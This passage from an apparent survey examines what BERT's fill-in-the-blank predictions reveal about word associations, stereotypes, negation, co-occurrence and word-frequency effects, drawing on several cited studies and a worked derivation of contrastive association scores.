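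The researchers couldn't ask BERT directly for an association, so they had it write sentences. Their program places the cue at a random position in a row of 5 to 16 tokens, with blanks everywhere else. It then picks one of the other positions at random, blanks it, and draws a new token according to BERT's probabilities. After 100 of these steps, the row is one sample sentence. The program generates at least 3,000 sentences for each cue and ranks other words by how many of the sentences contain them, leaving out very common words such as "the".

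The table shows the share of top-ranked words that people also gave as responses. For comparison, it includes a ranking based on the cosine similarity of BERT's stored word vectors and one based on the same counting in real sentences from BERT's training text.

| Source of the ranking | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by BERT | 36.8% | 32.7% | 28.1% | 19.5% |
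| BERT's stored word vectors | 24.7% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 7.3% |
| Real sentences from the training text | 54.3% | 39.9% | 32.5% | 22.4% |

BERT's predictions therefore contain more human-like associations than its vectors do, but fewer than the text it learned from. If the corpus is available, counting words in it is a better way to find out which words people associate. The order of the words matches less well than the words themselves. The rank correlation with the strength of people's associations is 0.21 for BERT's scores and 0.23 for the training text. More text doesn't necessarily help. RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019 with a much larger training corpus, scored 25.5% for the top word. Yao and colleagues suspect the cause is the quality of the added web text, because RoBERTa's sentences contained more web and email addresses.

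Human associations are often stronger in one direction. Yao and colleagues report that the stronger direction in BERT's sentences matched people's for 98.5% of the word pairs they could check. Their score for a cue and a response is the share of sentences containing the cue that also contain the response. In a single collection of sentences, reversing the pair changes only the denominator, so the stronger direction always runs toward the more common word. The result may therefore show little more than that people's associations also usually run toward the more common word.

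### Typical properties and relations between words

Another kind of human norm lists the properties that people consider important for a concept. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) put 509 nouns into 11 templates, using only nouns for which people had named at least one adjective, such as "colourful" for "bouquet". They counted BERT as correct on a noun if any of the noun's adjectives appeared in its top-k list. As a baseline, they ranked the words that most often come directly before the noun in Google's collection of web text.

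Accuracy was very low at k = 1 and rose at k = 5 and k = 10. The larger BERT did best with "most balloons are [MASK].", giving a correct adjective in its top ten for 56.4% of the nouns. The smaller BERT's best result was 43.6%, with a different template. With "a balloon is usually [MASK]." and "a balloon can be [MASK].", even the larger BERT did worse than the frequency baseline.

Some of BERT's predictions are reasonable but count as errors because people hadn't listed them. For "mittens", people had listed "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT proposed colours and words such as "thick" and "thin". Apidianaki and Garí Soler therefore asked two linguistics graduates to judge the larger BERT's predictions for 90 of the nouns.

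| Predictions per noun | All predictions | In the human norms | Most the norms allow | Both judges accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 90 | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| Top 5 | 450 | 50 | 327 | 130 |
| Top 10 | 900 | 89 | 355 | 224 |

The judges accepted more than twice as many predictions as matched the norms. But they both rejected, or disagreed about, more than half of the top words. Their disagreements were frequent, and one judge accepted 426 of the 900 predictions while the other accepted 291. A low score on such a test can therefore come from the model, the norms, or the difficulty of saying what a typical property is. It can also come from the training text, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow, which researchers call reporting bias.

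BERT did no better at predicting how widely a property applies. Apidianaki and Garí Soler blanked the first word of sentences such as "[MASK] apples are red." Among sentences where both "all" and "some" were in the top ten predictions, the smaller BERT ranked "all" above "some" in 56% of those where the property applies to most or all of the things named, and in 66% of those where it applies only to some. The first percentage would have been higher than the second if the predictions had reflected this difference.

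In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) wrote 10,507 unfinished sentences, such as "a wall is a part of a", about six relations between nouns, and had both people and models complete them. Four of the 48 participants completed each sentence with up to five words. The six models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and the left-to-right model Llama 3. A completion counted as correct if WordNet, a database of word meanings, listed it under the right relation.

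When the sentence asked for an opposite, people's most frequent answer was correct 90% of the time, and the best model's top answer was correct 57% of the time. For the other five relations, people averaged 66%, while the best models typically got about 30%. The answer key, WordNet, is imperfect, but this affects both people and models. Both say, for example, that a professor is part of a university, which WordNet doesn't list. Model size explains little of the gap between people and models. Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, beat BERT and RoBERTa on four relations, but the larger RoBERTa, with 355 million, was best at naming the parts of a thing and more specific kinds of it.

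The models were particularly poor at telling the relations apart. Cao and colleagues measured how clearly the words for the requested relation ranked above the words for each of the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs across the six relations. By their summary measure, people distinguished 21.3 of the 30 pairs, BERT's smaller version 7.5 and the larger Llama 12.3. For "an answer is similar to a", people wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", but five of the six models ranked "question" first. BERT and RoBERTa tended to favour opposites whichever relation was requested, perhaps because opposites often appear together in phrases like "day or night".

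"Question" is a good response to "answer" if a researcher only wants to know which words belong together, but a bad one if the researcher wants to know how they are related. Bao argues that the Fill-Mask Association Test measures propositions, such as who likes what, and not just which words occur together. Cao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a relation stated in the sentence always controls the prediction. Experiments with negation test this more directly.

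### People filling the same blanks

A word's cloze probability, the share of people who complete a sentence with it, is the human measure most like a filler's probability. *What BERT is not* (2019) treats cloze probability as the best available standard for human prediction, because people usually have no time limit and can use the whole context.

The largest comparisons use a 2020 dataset of 3,085 English sentences missing their last word, each with at least 100 responses from people. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) concluded that language models' predictions don't match people's answers in either words or meaning. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used the same data to test Pythia, a family of left-to-right models. Their results are only indirect evidence about BERT, which is trained differently.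 But when the blank is at the end of a sentence, BERT has little more context than a left-to-right model.

The largest Pythia model tested fit the human probabilities best, with a correlation of 0.49. Its words were often sensible. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's top answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", while the model's included "swarm", "bee", "colony" and what were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". It was less accurate about how often people chose each word, and gave only about 25% probability to words that three quarters of people had chosen. Its rankings also correlated much more strongly with the counts of short word sequences in Wikipedia (0.48) than people's answers did (0.18).

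Some of the disagreement comes from the human data. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) uses datasets with about 40 to 90 responses per blank. With 40 responses, a word that one person wrote gets a probability of 2.5%, and a word that nobody wrote gets zero. People also seldom write rare words, and they may write "couch" when "sofa" would have suited them as well. A model gives each of these words its own probability, however small.

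Nair and Oh tested whether such fine distinctions matter by using both kinds of probability to predict how long people take to read each word. The left-to-right model GPT-2 predicted reading times better than the human responses did on four of six measures. They then made GPT-2's probabilities coarser in three separate ways: by drawing only as many words from the model as people had supplied, by merging words with similar meanings, and by removing rare words. Each change made the predictions worse, and GPT-2 lost its advantage when the numbers of responses were equal.

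Small samples don't explain all of the disagreement, though. If 75 out of 100 people give the same answer, the standard error is only about 4 percentage points, far too small to account for the model's 25% for such words. Rarer fillers are very hard to check against human answers. In the invented Texas example, "cattle" had a probability of 0.2% in the New York sentence. If that were also the true human figure, it would take about 1,500 people to have a 95% chance of seeing the word even once. Researchers can therefore use human completions to check the most probable fillers, but not the ratios between improbable words on which many association scores depend. Nair and Oh add that larger samples wouldn't remove every difference, because writing down a word at leisure differs from anticipating it while reading.

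### What a match can prove

A correlation with labour statistics doesn't show that a model contains stereotypes, or that it has learned anything about the labour market beyond what its text reflects. If most nurses in a corpus are women because most real nurses are women, a model that reproduces the corpus will match the statistics. A corpus of novels full of stereotyped characters could produce a similar match, since stereotypes about jobs often point in the same direction as the real proportions. On both of Bao's short lists, the fill-mask scores agree more closely with embeddings, which also come from text, than with the official records, as one would expect if the scores mainly measure how people write.

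A correlation also depends only on the order and relative spacing of the scores. Adding the same amount to all 50 occupation scores would leave the 0.74 unchanged, even if every job then appeared to lean male. The correlation therefore supports the claim that the models link plumbing with men more than they link nursing with men, but not a claim about which way a single job leans.

Bao's studies of attitudes and stereotypes each tried to reproduce an effect that earlier research had found. Their success shows that the method can detect well-known associations. It is much weaker evidence of how often the method would report an association that people don't have, which matters most for anyone using it to discover something new. The "notice" and "ignore" controls are a first test of this, but two of the four produced clear effects of their own.

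A researcher who tries several templates and reports only the one that agrees best will overstate the agreement. Across Bao's 48 combinations of model and template, the correlation with the share of male workers ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. Bao reports them all and uses the average, which avoids this problem among these 48 combinations. However, the studies were exploratory, with no public plan that fixed the templates in advance, and Bao encourages others to register one. The 56.4% for noun properties is also the best result from 11 templates, and the same nouns were used both to pick the template and to measure its accuracy. Choosing the template on half of the nouns and reporting its accuracy on the other half would give a fairer figure.

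## What a likely filler does not show

A high-ranking filler is a word that the model predicts a writer would have put in the blank. The ranking alone does not show that the model holds the completed sentence to be true, or that the association will affect what the model does in an application, though users of the method often draw one of these conclusions.

### Negated sentences

If a model's top filler expressed what the model held to be true, adding "not" to the sentence should usually change the filler. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took fill-in-the-blank sentences from earlier tests of BERT's factual knowledge and wrote negated versions of 42,867 of them. The table shows the top filler from the larger version of BERT for five sentences, and its percentages are converted from rounded log probabilities. The last column comes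 from a second experiment, in which they put a misleading one-word question before the original sentence.

| Original sentence | Original | Negated | After a misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can [MASK]. | fly (61%) | fly (74%) | "Talk?": talk (82%) |
| A beagle is a type of [MASK]. | dog (90%) | dog (82%) | "Pigeon?": dog (27%) |
| Platonism is named after [MASK]. | Plato (22%) | Plato (79%) | "Cicero?": Cicero (10%) |
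| Quran is a [MASK] text. | religious (37%) | religious (33%) | "Secular?": religious (22%) |
| Lexus is owned by [MASK]. | Toyota (25%) | Ferrari (37%) | "Microsoft?": Microsoft (30%) |

BERT gives "fly" an even higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". In the two largest of the eight sets of questions, which contain about 33,000 of the sentences, the top filler stayed the same 45% and 54% of the time when the sentence was negated. The figures for the other sets ranged from 0.3% to 42%, but a new top filler wasn't always sensible. The lowest figure is for dates of birth. People rarely write that somebody was not born in a given year, and BERT's predictions for that set were often nonsense.

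The rest of the ranking also changed little. In six of the eight sets, the rank correlation between the original and negated predictions was about 0.85 or higher. Almost any two similar sentences would have a high correlation, because most of the vocabulary fits neither. As a check, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of positive sentences about different subjects, such as Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. In all but two sets, adding "not" changed the ranking significantly less than changing the subject did.

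Truth does little to narrow down the words that could complete a negated sentence. Nearly every noun in the vocabulary, including "cat", "bridge" and "opera", would make "A beagle is not a type of ___" true. Writers mostly deny things that a reader might otherwise believe, so even a perfect predictor of text would favour words related to the topic. It might well rank "fly" high after "Birds cannot", since people do write about birds that can't fly, even though the completed sentence is false of birds in general. A high rank for "dog" in the beagle sentence is harder to explain this way, because few people would write that a beagle is not a type of dog.

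Kassner and Schütze also tested whether filling blanks can teach a model negation when the text contains plenty of it. They trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The 200 subjects belonged to ten groups whose members had the same properties. For 30% of the subjects, they left either the positive or the negative sentences out of the corpus and used them for the test. The model was right on about 90% of the training sentences and about 20% of the new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified all the new sentences correctly. The network can therefore learn negation, but filling blanks did not teach it to apply negation to new cases.

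### Words placed near the blank

The experiment with misleading words used only questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly. For the largest set, 7,034 facts from the database Wikidata, putting a random word in front of the question made 22% of the answers wrong. A strong competitor, meaning a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked high, made 60% wrong. With 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the competitor and the question, 41% were still wrong. For 386 birthplaces, the competitor made 99.5% of the answers wrong.

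These results show that BERT's correct answers are fragile, but they don't show that BERT confused birds with talkers. "Talk? Birds can talk." is natural dialogue, and in real text a one-word question often introduces a sentence that repeats the word. A person answering a quiz would ignore the first word, but nothing in BERT's training indicated that the prompt was a quiz question.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, controlled for the mere presence of an extra word by comparing a related word with an unrelated one. In semantic priming, people respond faster to a word such as "pilot" after a related word such as "airplane". Misra and colleagues took 2,112 sets of words from priming experiments with people, each with a target, a related word and an unrelated word. They hid the target in sentences from short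 stories, put one of the other two words in front, and calculated

facilitation = log₂ P(target | related word, sentence) − log₂ P(target | unrelated word, sentence)

A value of 1 means the related word makes the target twice as probable as the unrelated word does. This is the log probability ratio Bao uses to measure association, except for the base of the logarithm.

A related word helped most when the sentence revealed almost nothing about the target, as in "the last word of this sentence is [MASK]." In such sentences, synonyms, opposites and members of the same category helped most. Misra and colleagues measured a sentence's predictability by the probability of its most likely filler, and the effect shrank as predictability rose. They then applied a stricter test, counting a related word as helpful only if the target was also more probable than with no extra word. Once the most likely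 filler had a probability above about 70%, a related word on its own helped the smaller BERT in fewer than half of cases.

In very predictable sentences, a related word can make the target less likely, which breaks the assumption behind an association score. For "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast.", the larger BERT gave "bacon" 78% after the unrelated word "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" fell out of the top five predictions, so it had at most 3%, the probability of the fifth word. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore about −3 or lower. Anyone who used it as an association score would conclude that BERT links bacon more closely with meteorites than with pork. In another sentence, about a young artist, "painting" fell from 79% after "champagne" to 10% after "drawing", because BERT gave "drawing" itself 88%. A low score can thus mean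 that BERT favored a related word for the blank, or that the sentence had already made the target nearly certain.

Repeating a word can also raise or lower its predicted probability, depending on where the blank is. In *When More Becomes Less* (August 2026), Wang put up to 30 copies of a noun before a blank and measured the noun's probability. When the blank came directly after the copies, the probability rose and then levelled off. When the blank was in a new sentence, the average probability in the smaller ModernBERT peaked at 67% after three copies and fell to 37% after 30. In the larger version, it fell from 40% after one copy to 26% after 30.

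Wang tested 13 models, two of them masked, and emphasises the drop from each word's highest probability to its probability after 30 copies. This drop is reliably above zero in every model, but it can never be negative, because Wang includes the 30-copy value when looking for the highest. The average curves, which are better evidence, turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, including both masked ones. In the larger ModernBERT, replacing the copies with words of similar meaning left the noun's probability at about 3% or less, although its synonyms together reached 32%. The noun's own probability rose mostly because the exact word was repeated. This matters for studies that use long passages as contexts, because the word of interest may already occur several times in them.

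### Whether predictions agree with each other

Beliefs also imply other beliefs. If a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, then a humanoid is an artifact. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested 666 such chains from WordNet, using BERT's vectors rather than its fillers. They took the vectors for the two words in a pair, each in an example sentence, and gave the pair the same label as the most similar pair in a labelled set. This method classified 72.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

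When the method got the first two links of a chain right, it also got the third right 82.4% of the time. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT lacks the ability to make logically consistent predictions. The figure is well above the 66.2% for the third link overall, so the three answers are related, but they could be related without any logic. The pair "humanoid" and "artifact" shares one word with each of the other two pairs, so words whose vectors are easy to classify in the first two links will tend to be easy in the third. The experiment tests vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about fillers. The negated sentences test consistency more directly, and BERT often gives the same answer to a question and its opposite.

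### What in the training text produces the prediction

BERT might complete "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]." with "Chicago" just because Obama and Chicago often appear in the same sentence. A correlation between how often names appear together and what BERT predicts wouldn't prove this, since true facts also make names appear together. The clearest test would be to change how often the names appear together in the training text and train BERT again, but this is expensive. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the effect from existing models and their training text in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*.

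The researchers counted how often each subject, such as Safari, appeared in the same sentence as each possible answer, such as Apple or Google. For each subject and template, they compared the two answers that appeared with the subject most often, adjusting for the rough size of the counts, and measured how much more often BERT predicted the more frequent one. Some templates stated a different relation that called for the same type of answer, such as "was sold to" instead of "is a product of". A model whose predictions didn't depend on the relation would give the same answer to both.

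The smaller BERT was 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when that answer was the subject's most frequent companion. A model that always chose the most frequent companion would score 100 on this measure, and one that always gave the correct fact would score 0.2. BERT with random weights scored 0.3, so the effect comes from training. Elazar and colleagues estimated two other effects in the same way. BERT was 12.4 points more likely to choose the answer that most often appears with the template, whatever the subject, and only 3.0 points more likely to choose an answer when the exact completed sentence appeared in the training text.

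Across 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training text, the effect of the most frequent companion averaged 17.8 points. In a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained on the same text, it was only 5.8. The answer's link with the template had a much larger effect in that model, at 16.6. They suspect the difference comes from BERT's additional training on pairs of passages. Models trained on the same text can make predictions in different ways, so a filler does not simply reflect counts in the corpus.

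The effect also depends on the question. On average across the 25 models, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals, 2 for places of birth and almost zero for people's occupations. A small effect doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, since it may have learned neither the fact nor the shortcut. All these estimates assume that Elazar and colleagues measured everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. With that reservation, the study is good evidence that co-occurrence drives some of BERT's answers but is far from the only influence on them.

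Another way to separate co-occurrence from sentence structure is to shuffle the words in each sentence before training. After fine-tuning, the models that Sinha and colleagues trained this way scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a model trained on normal text. Their tests without fine-tuning are more relevant to blank-filling. These tests hid a word and compared the probabilities the models gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical filler. In one test, the models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "The books on the shelf [MASK] old."

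| Model's training text | Verbs after an intervening noun | The same test with nonsense sentences | Other pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 91.2% | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled sentences | 59.0% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 65.4% | 60.9% | 50.1% |

In the first test, shuffling lowered the score by 32 points, about ten times the drop in the fine-tuned tasks, and left the model no better than one that had never seen which words occur together. There was no such gap on the nonsense sentences, though those results varied widely between training runs. Raw predictions from a normally trained model reflect word order, at least for grammar, so Sinha and colleagues' conclusion about co-occurrence statistics applies less to blank-filling than it first seems.

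The shuffled models were not purely co-occurrence models either. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the software split them into tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together and in order. This taught the model something about position. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's vectors could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for one with no information about position. The shuffled model also scored 8.1 points lower than the normal one on average on a group of harder tasks, including working out whom a pronoun refers to, even after fine-tuning.

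### Whether the scores measure propositions

These results are relevant to Bao's claim that the Fill-Mask Association Test measures propositions in language and not just links between words. A proposition states how things are related, and can be true or false. In Bao's example, "We like Peter" expresses a positive attitude toward Peter, while "Peter likes watching disaster movies" doesn't, although both put "Peter" close to a form of "like".

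Bao's best evidence is the control with "notice" and "ignore", which did not reproduce the preferences found with "like" and "dislike". This counts against overall pleasantness as the explanation, because "notice" is also the more positive word of its pair, so a general link between flowers and anything positive should have appeared with both pairs.

The control doesn't rule out co-occurrence, however, because "like" and "notice" appear near different words in the training text. If people write "like" near flowers more often than near insects, but "notice" equally often near both, a model that ignored sentence structure would also pass. Bao also changed who holds the attitude, from "I" to "Most people". The effect for preferring instruments over weapons fell from 0.61 to 0.25, but the effects for the other three preferences changed by at most 0.04. No outside evidence shows which of these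 results is right.

A more decisive test would keep the important words and change only how they relate. For example, in "I do not [MASK] roses.", a model that responded to the meaning of the whole sentence should reverse the usual difference between flowers and insects on "like" and "dislike". Kassner and Schütze's results give reason to doubt that BERT would do this reliably.

Most of Bao's sentences can't show whether a model tracks the relation between words or only which words occur together, because the words alone make the relation clear. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, found that scrambling a sentence changes models' predictions less when the order of its words adds little information. "Most men prioritize career goals" leaves little doubt about who prioritises what, even with its words scrambled, so both kinds of model would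 probably favour the same filler. Researchers can therefore use Bao's sentences to ask about a proposition, but a high score doesn't prove that the proposition determined the answer rather than the words in it.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Most applications of masked models don't fill blanks. Developers usually replace the final step, which scores the vocabulary, with a new component that takes the model's vectors as input, and train it for a task such as sorting documents. An association found in the fillers may affect the result, but only if the vectors contain the relevant information and the new component uses it.

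Kurita and colleagues looked for such an effect in a system that uses BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage refers to one of two named people or to neither. In the training data, 9.8% of female pronouns and 10.3% of male ones referred to neither. The system gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones, so it overestimated "neither" more for female pronouns.

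To connect this error with BERT's fillers, Kurita and colleagues sorted the passages into 20 topics and scored the main words of each topic with the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]", using "men" and "women" as targets. They then compared each passage's score with the probability that its female pronoun referred to neither person. They call the score and the probability "highly correlated", but the rank correlation was 0.207. That result is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹), yet the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks (0.207² ≈ 0.04). The topics may also differ in other ways that make pronouns harder to resolve, and the study did not change BERT's associations to see whether the errors changed too.

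Larger comparisons examine whether models with higher bias scores are also more biased in applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested hundreds of systems built on word embeddings and found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) compared seven masked models and three versions of each altered to reduce bias, 28 in total. It ranked them by three bias scores computed from word probabilities and by three measures of bias in applications, including one based on predicting people's occupations from short biographies. The correlations between the two kinds of ranking were weak and inconsistent, with or without fine-tuning.

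A smaller study, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), had more mixed results. It fine-tuned five language models to predict occupations from biographies. Some bias measures, including a version of the older cosine test, correlated strongly with the results on this task, but a widely used test that compares the probabilities of paired sentences correlated less strongly. With only five models, one unusual model can produce or hide a strong correlation.

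Part of the disagreement comes from comparing measures of different things. A model's associations between men and careers need not predict how a hate-speech detector built on it treats women. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a bias metric that had correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations when earlier researchers calculated both on the same biographies. Calculating the metric on a different dataset nearly eliminated the correlation (r² = 0.025).

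*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated part of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study, but took the words for the bias score from the application's own test data. The correlations with bias in resolving pronouns were now moderate to high, while those for hate speech remained near zero. This result is for word embeddings, so it is only tentative evidence about masked models. It suggests that a score has the best chance of predicting behaviour when it uses the words and associations that matter in the application. Even for pronouns, the 2024 paper advises practitioners not to replace a test of the application with an association score, because the score might underestimate the bias.

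## How word frequency shapes the ranking

A word can rank high in a list of fillers because it suits the sentence or because it is common in every kind of text. Researchers design association scores to separate these two causes. How well the scores do this depends partly on where a model's preference for common words comes from. In BERT, much of it comes from the last step of the prediction.

### The fixed part of a score

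Before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, BERT computes a score for each token. Written out for a single token w in a context c, the equations that Kobayashi and colleagues give for this step become

s_w(c) = h(c)·e_w + b_LN·e_w + b_w

Here e_w is the token's stored vector, h(c) is the transformed and rescaled vector at the blank, and each dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding up the products. The rescaling step, layer normalisation, ends by adding b_LN, a list of 768 numbers that is the same for every sentence. The last term, b_w, is a single number the model learned for each token.

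Only h(c) depends on the sentence. The other two terms together make up the context-free preference:

f_w = b_LN·e_w + b_w

The term b_LN·e_w raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount in every context, and it closely follows how common the token is. Its rank correlation with the token's frequency in the training text is 0.84 in the smaller BERT and 0.74 in the larger one.

Such a term is a plausible result of training because, when the visible words reveal little about the blank, a model gets the lowest average penalty by predicting words in proportion to their frequency. A fixed bonus for common words provides this default, and h(c) then adjusts it to fit the sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that h(c) is almost at right angles to b_LN. The cosine between them averages 0.08 in absolute value, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors with this many dimensions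 and 1 for vectors that point in the same or opposite directions. The vector at the blank therefore contains little of this frequency information until the model adds the bias.

The division into two parts isn't exact. If h(c) has features common to all sentences, they also add the same amount to a given token's score in every sentence. This doesn't affect the comparisons below, which cancel anything constant across sentences, whichever term it comes from.

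### Deleting the biases

To measure what the biases do, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted them one at a time. They took 5,000 passages of web text, hid some of the tokens as in BERT's training, and averaged the model's probabilities over all the blanks. They then compared this average with the token frequencies in BERT's training text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

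| Model | All biases kept | Without b_LN | Without b_w | Without the bias of an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Larger BERT | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Deleting b_LN nearly doubled the divergence in both models, making rare tokens more probable and common ones less probable. Deleting b_w had little effect, which is surprising, since b_w has a separate number for every token and could store the logarithm of its frequency. The experiment didn't delete b_LN and b_w together, so it doesn't show what the whole context-free preference contributes.

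The figures are averages over many blanks and don't show how far any single ranking would change. Even without the biases, BERT will often favour common words, because the visible words show that the blank needs an article or a preposition. Some of the original 0.20 may come from the difference between web text and the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on.

Deleting b_LN before reading a ranking is not a reliable way to correct it for word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on left-to-right models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. In the smallest GPT-2, deleting the bias made predictions much worse, raising perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9. In the second-largest version, perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 13.6, but the divergence from corpus frequencies also barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.17. The larger model must store most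 of its frequency information somewhere else. They did not test RoBERTa or other masked models, so their results don't show whether the same edit would work there. Comparing probabilities is safer because it doesn't require knowing where a model stores frequency information.

### What each comparison cancels

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P(w | c) = h(c)·e_w + f_w − log Z(c)

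Z(c) is the normaliser, the softmax denominator, which is the same for all fillers in a context. The table shows what remains after each kind of comparison, for fillers a and b and contexts A and B.

| Comparison | What remains |
|---|---|
| One filler, one context | h(A)·e_a + f_a − log Z(A) |
| Two fillers, one context | h(A)·(e_a − e_b) + f_a − f_b |
| One filler, two contexts | [h(A) − h(B)]·e_a − [log Z(A) − log Z(B)] |
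| Two fillers, two contexts | [h(A) − h(B)]·(e_a − e_b) |

A filler's log probability includes both the normaliser and BERT's context-free preference for that word. Subtracting the log probability of another filler in the same sentence removes the normaliser but leaves the difference between the two words' context-free preferences. If filler a is a much more common word than filler b, it may score higher in almost every sentence.

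Bao's log probability ratio compares one filler across two contexts, which removes the model's context-free preference for that filler but leaves the normalisers. A filler with high probability in one context then lowers the ratio of every other filler. This probably explains why "painting" became so unlikely after "drawing" in Misra and colleagues' experiment. "Painting" still had about five sixths of the probability not assigned to "drawing", so its probability relative to the other words hardly fell.

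The twofold contrast removes both. Take the difference for a between the two contexts, then subtract the same difference for b:

[log P(a | A) − log P(a | B)] − [log P(b | A) − log P(b | B)]

In each square bracket, the filler's own preference is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The normalisers are the same in both brackets, so subtracting one bracket from the other removes them. Only the interaction between the contexts and the fillers remains.

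Kurita and colleagues' difference score is this formula with the double-masked sentence "[MASK] is a [MASK]." as context B. Dividing by the baseline probability corrects for how common "he" is, and subtracting the score for "she" cancels the normalisers of the two sentences.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model fills the blanks in "I [MASK] roses." and "I [MASK] wasps.", and its context-free preference is 5 for "like" and 1 for "dislike". The logarithm of the normaliser is 11 for roses and 10.5 for wasps.

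| Sentence and filler | Context term | Context-free preference | Score | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roses, "like" | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 | 13.5% |
| Roses, "dislike" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| Wasps, "like" | 3.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | −2.0 | 13.5% |
| Wasps, "dislike" | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | −5.0 | 0.67% |

"Like" is 148 times as probable as "dislike" for roses and 20 times as probable for wasps. The context term for wasps favours "dislike", but the ranking alone would suggest that the model associates wasps with liking. Comparing "like" alone across the two sentences would show no difference, because its context term and the normaliser fall by the same amount. The twofold contrast is (−2 + 7) − (−2 + 5) = 2, and the context terms alone give the same value: (4 − 3) − (3.5 − 4.5) = 2.

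If "dislike" were as common as "like", with the same context-free preference of 5, it would outrank "like" for wasps, scoring 9.5 against 8.5. The normalisers would also change, but the twofold contrast would still be 2.

The cancellation also removes some real information. From a contrast of 2, we can tell that the model links roses with liking more than it does wasps, but not whether it links wasps with liking at all. People may well write more often about things they like than about things they dislike. If so, part of the general lead of "like" reflects what writers express, and the contrast discards that too.

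The same result follows from probability theory for a model that reproduces its training text perfectly. For such a model,

log P(w | c) = log P(c | w) + log P(w) − log P(c)

where P(w) is how common the word is and P(c | w) is the share of its occurrences that have context c. The twofold contrast removes P(w) and P(c), leaving a comparison of how the occurrences of each word are divided between the contexts. If "cattle" became twice as common in every context alike, its contrast with "clothes" in the Texas example would stay the same.

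### Frequency effects that survive

The cancellation is exact only for a preference that is the same in both contexts. A model may depend more on frequency when a sentence gives it little else to go on. Suppose that a word's score rises by k times the logarithm of its frequency, and that k differs between contexts. The twofold contrast then keeps an extra term:

[k(A) − k(B)] × log(frequency of a ÷ frequency of b)

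Suppose k is 0.7 in an informative sentence A and 1.0 in a vague sentence B, and word a is 100 times as common as word b. The extra term is then −0.3 × ln 100 ≈ −1.38, which would make a's association with A, relative to b's, look about four times weaker than it should. If the two words are equally common, the extra term is zero however much k varies.

Good evidence shows that frequency matters in vague sentences, but it doesn't show how much k varies. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, measured BERT's log probabilities for words at the end of "My word is". More common words scored higher, as they did in a sentence about picking a random word from a dictionary. A constant preference for common words, whatever the context, would also produce this result. To find out whether k changes, one would also have to measure the effect of frequency in informative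 sentences.

Researchers can check whether contrasting their own pair of contexts removes the effect of word frequency. They can compute the log probability ratio for several hundred words unrelated to their question and plot it against the logarithm of each word's frequency. The normalisers shift all the points by the same amount, so they don't affect the slope. A slope near zero means the contrast has removed the effect of frequency. If there is a clear slope, comparing a common filler with a rare one will give a distorted score.

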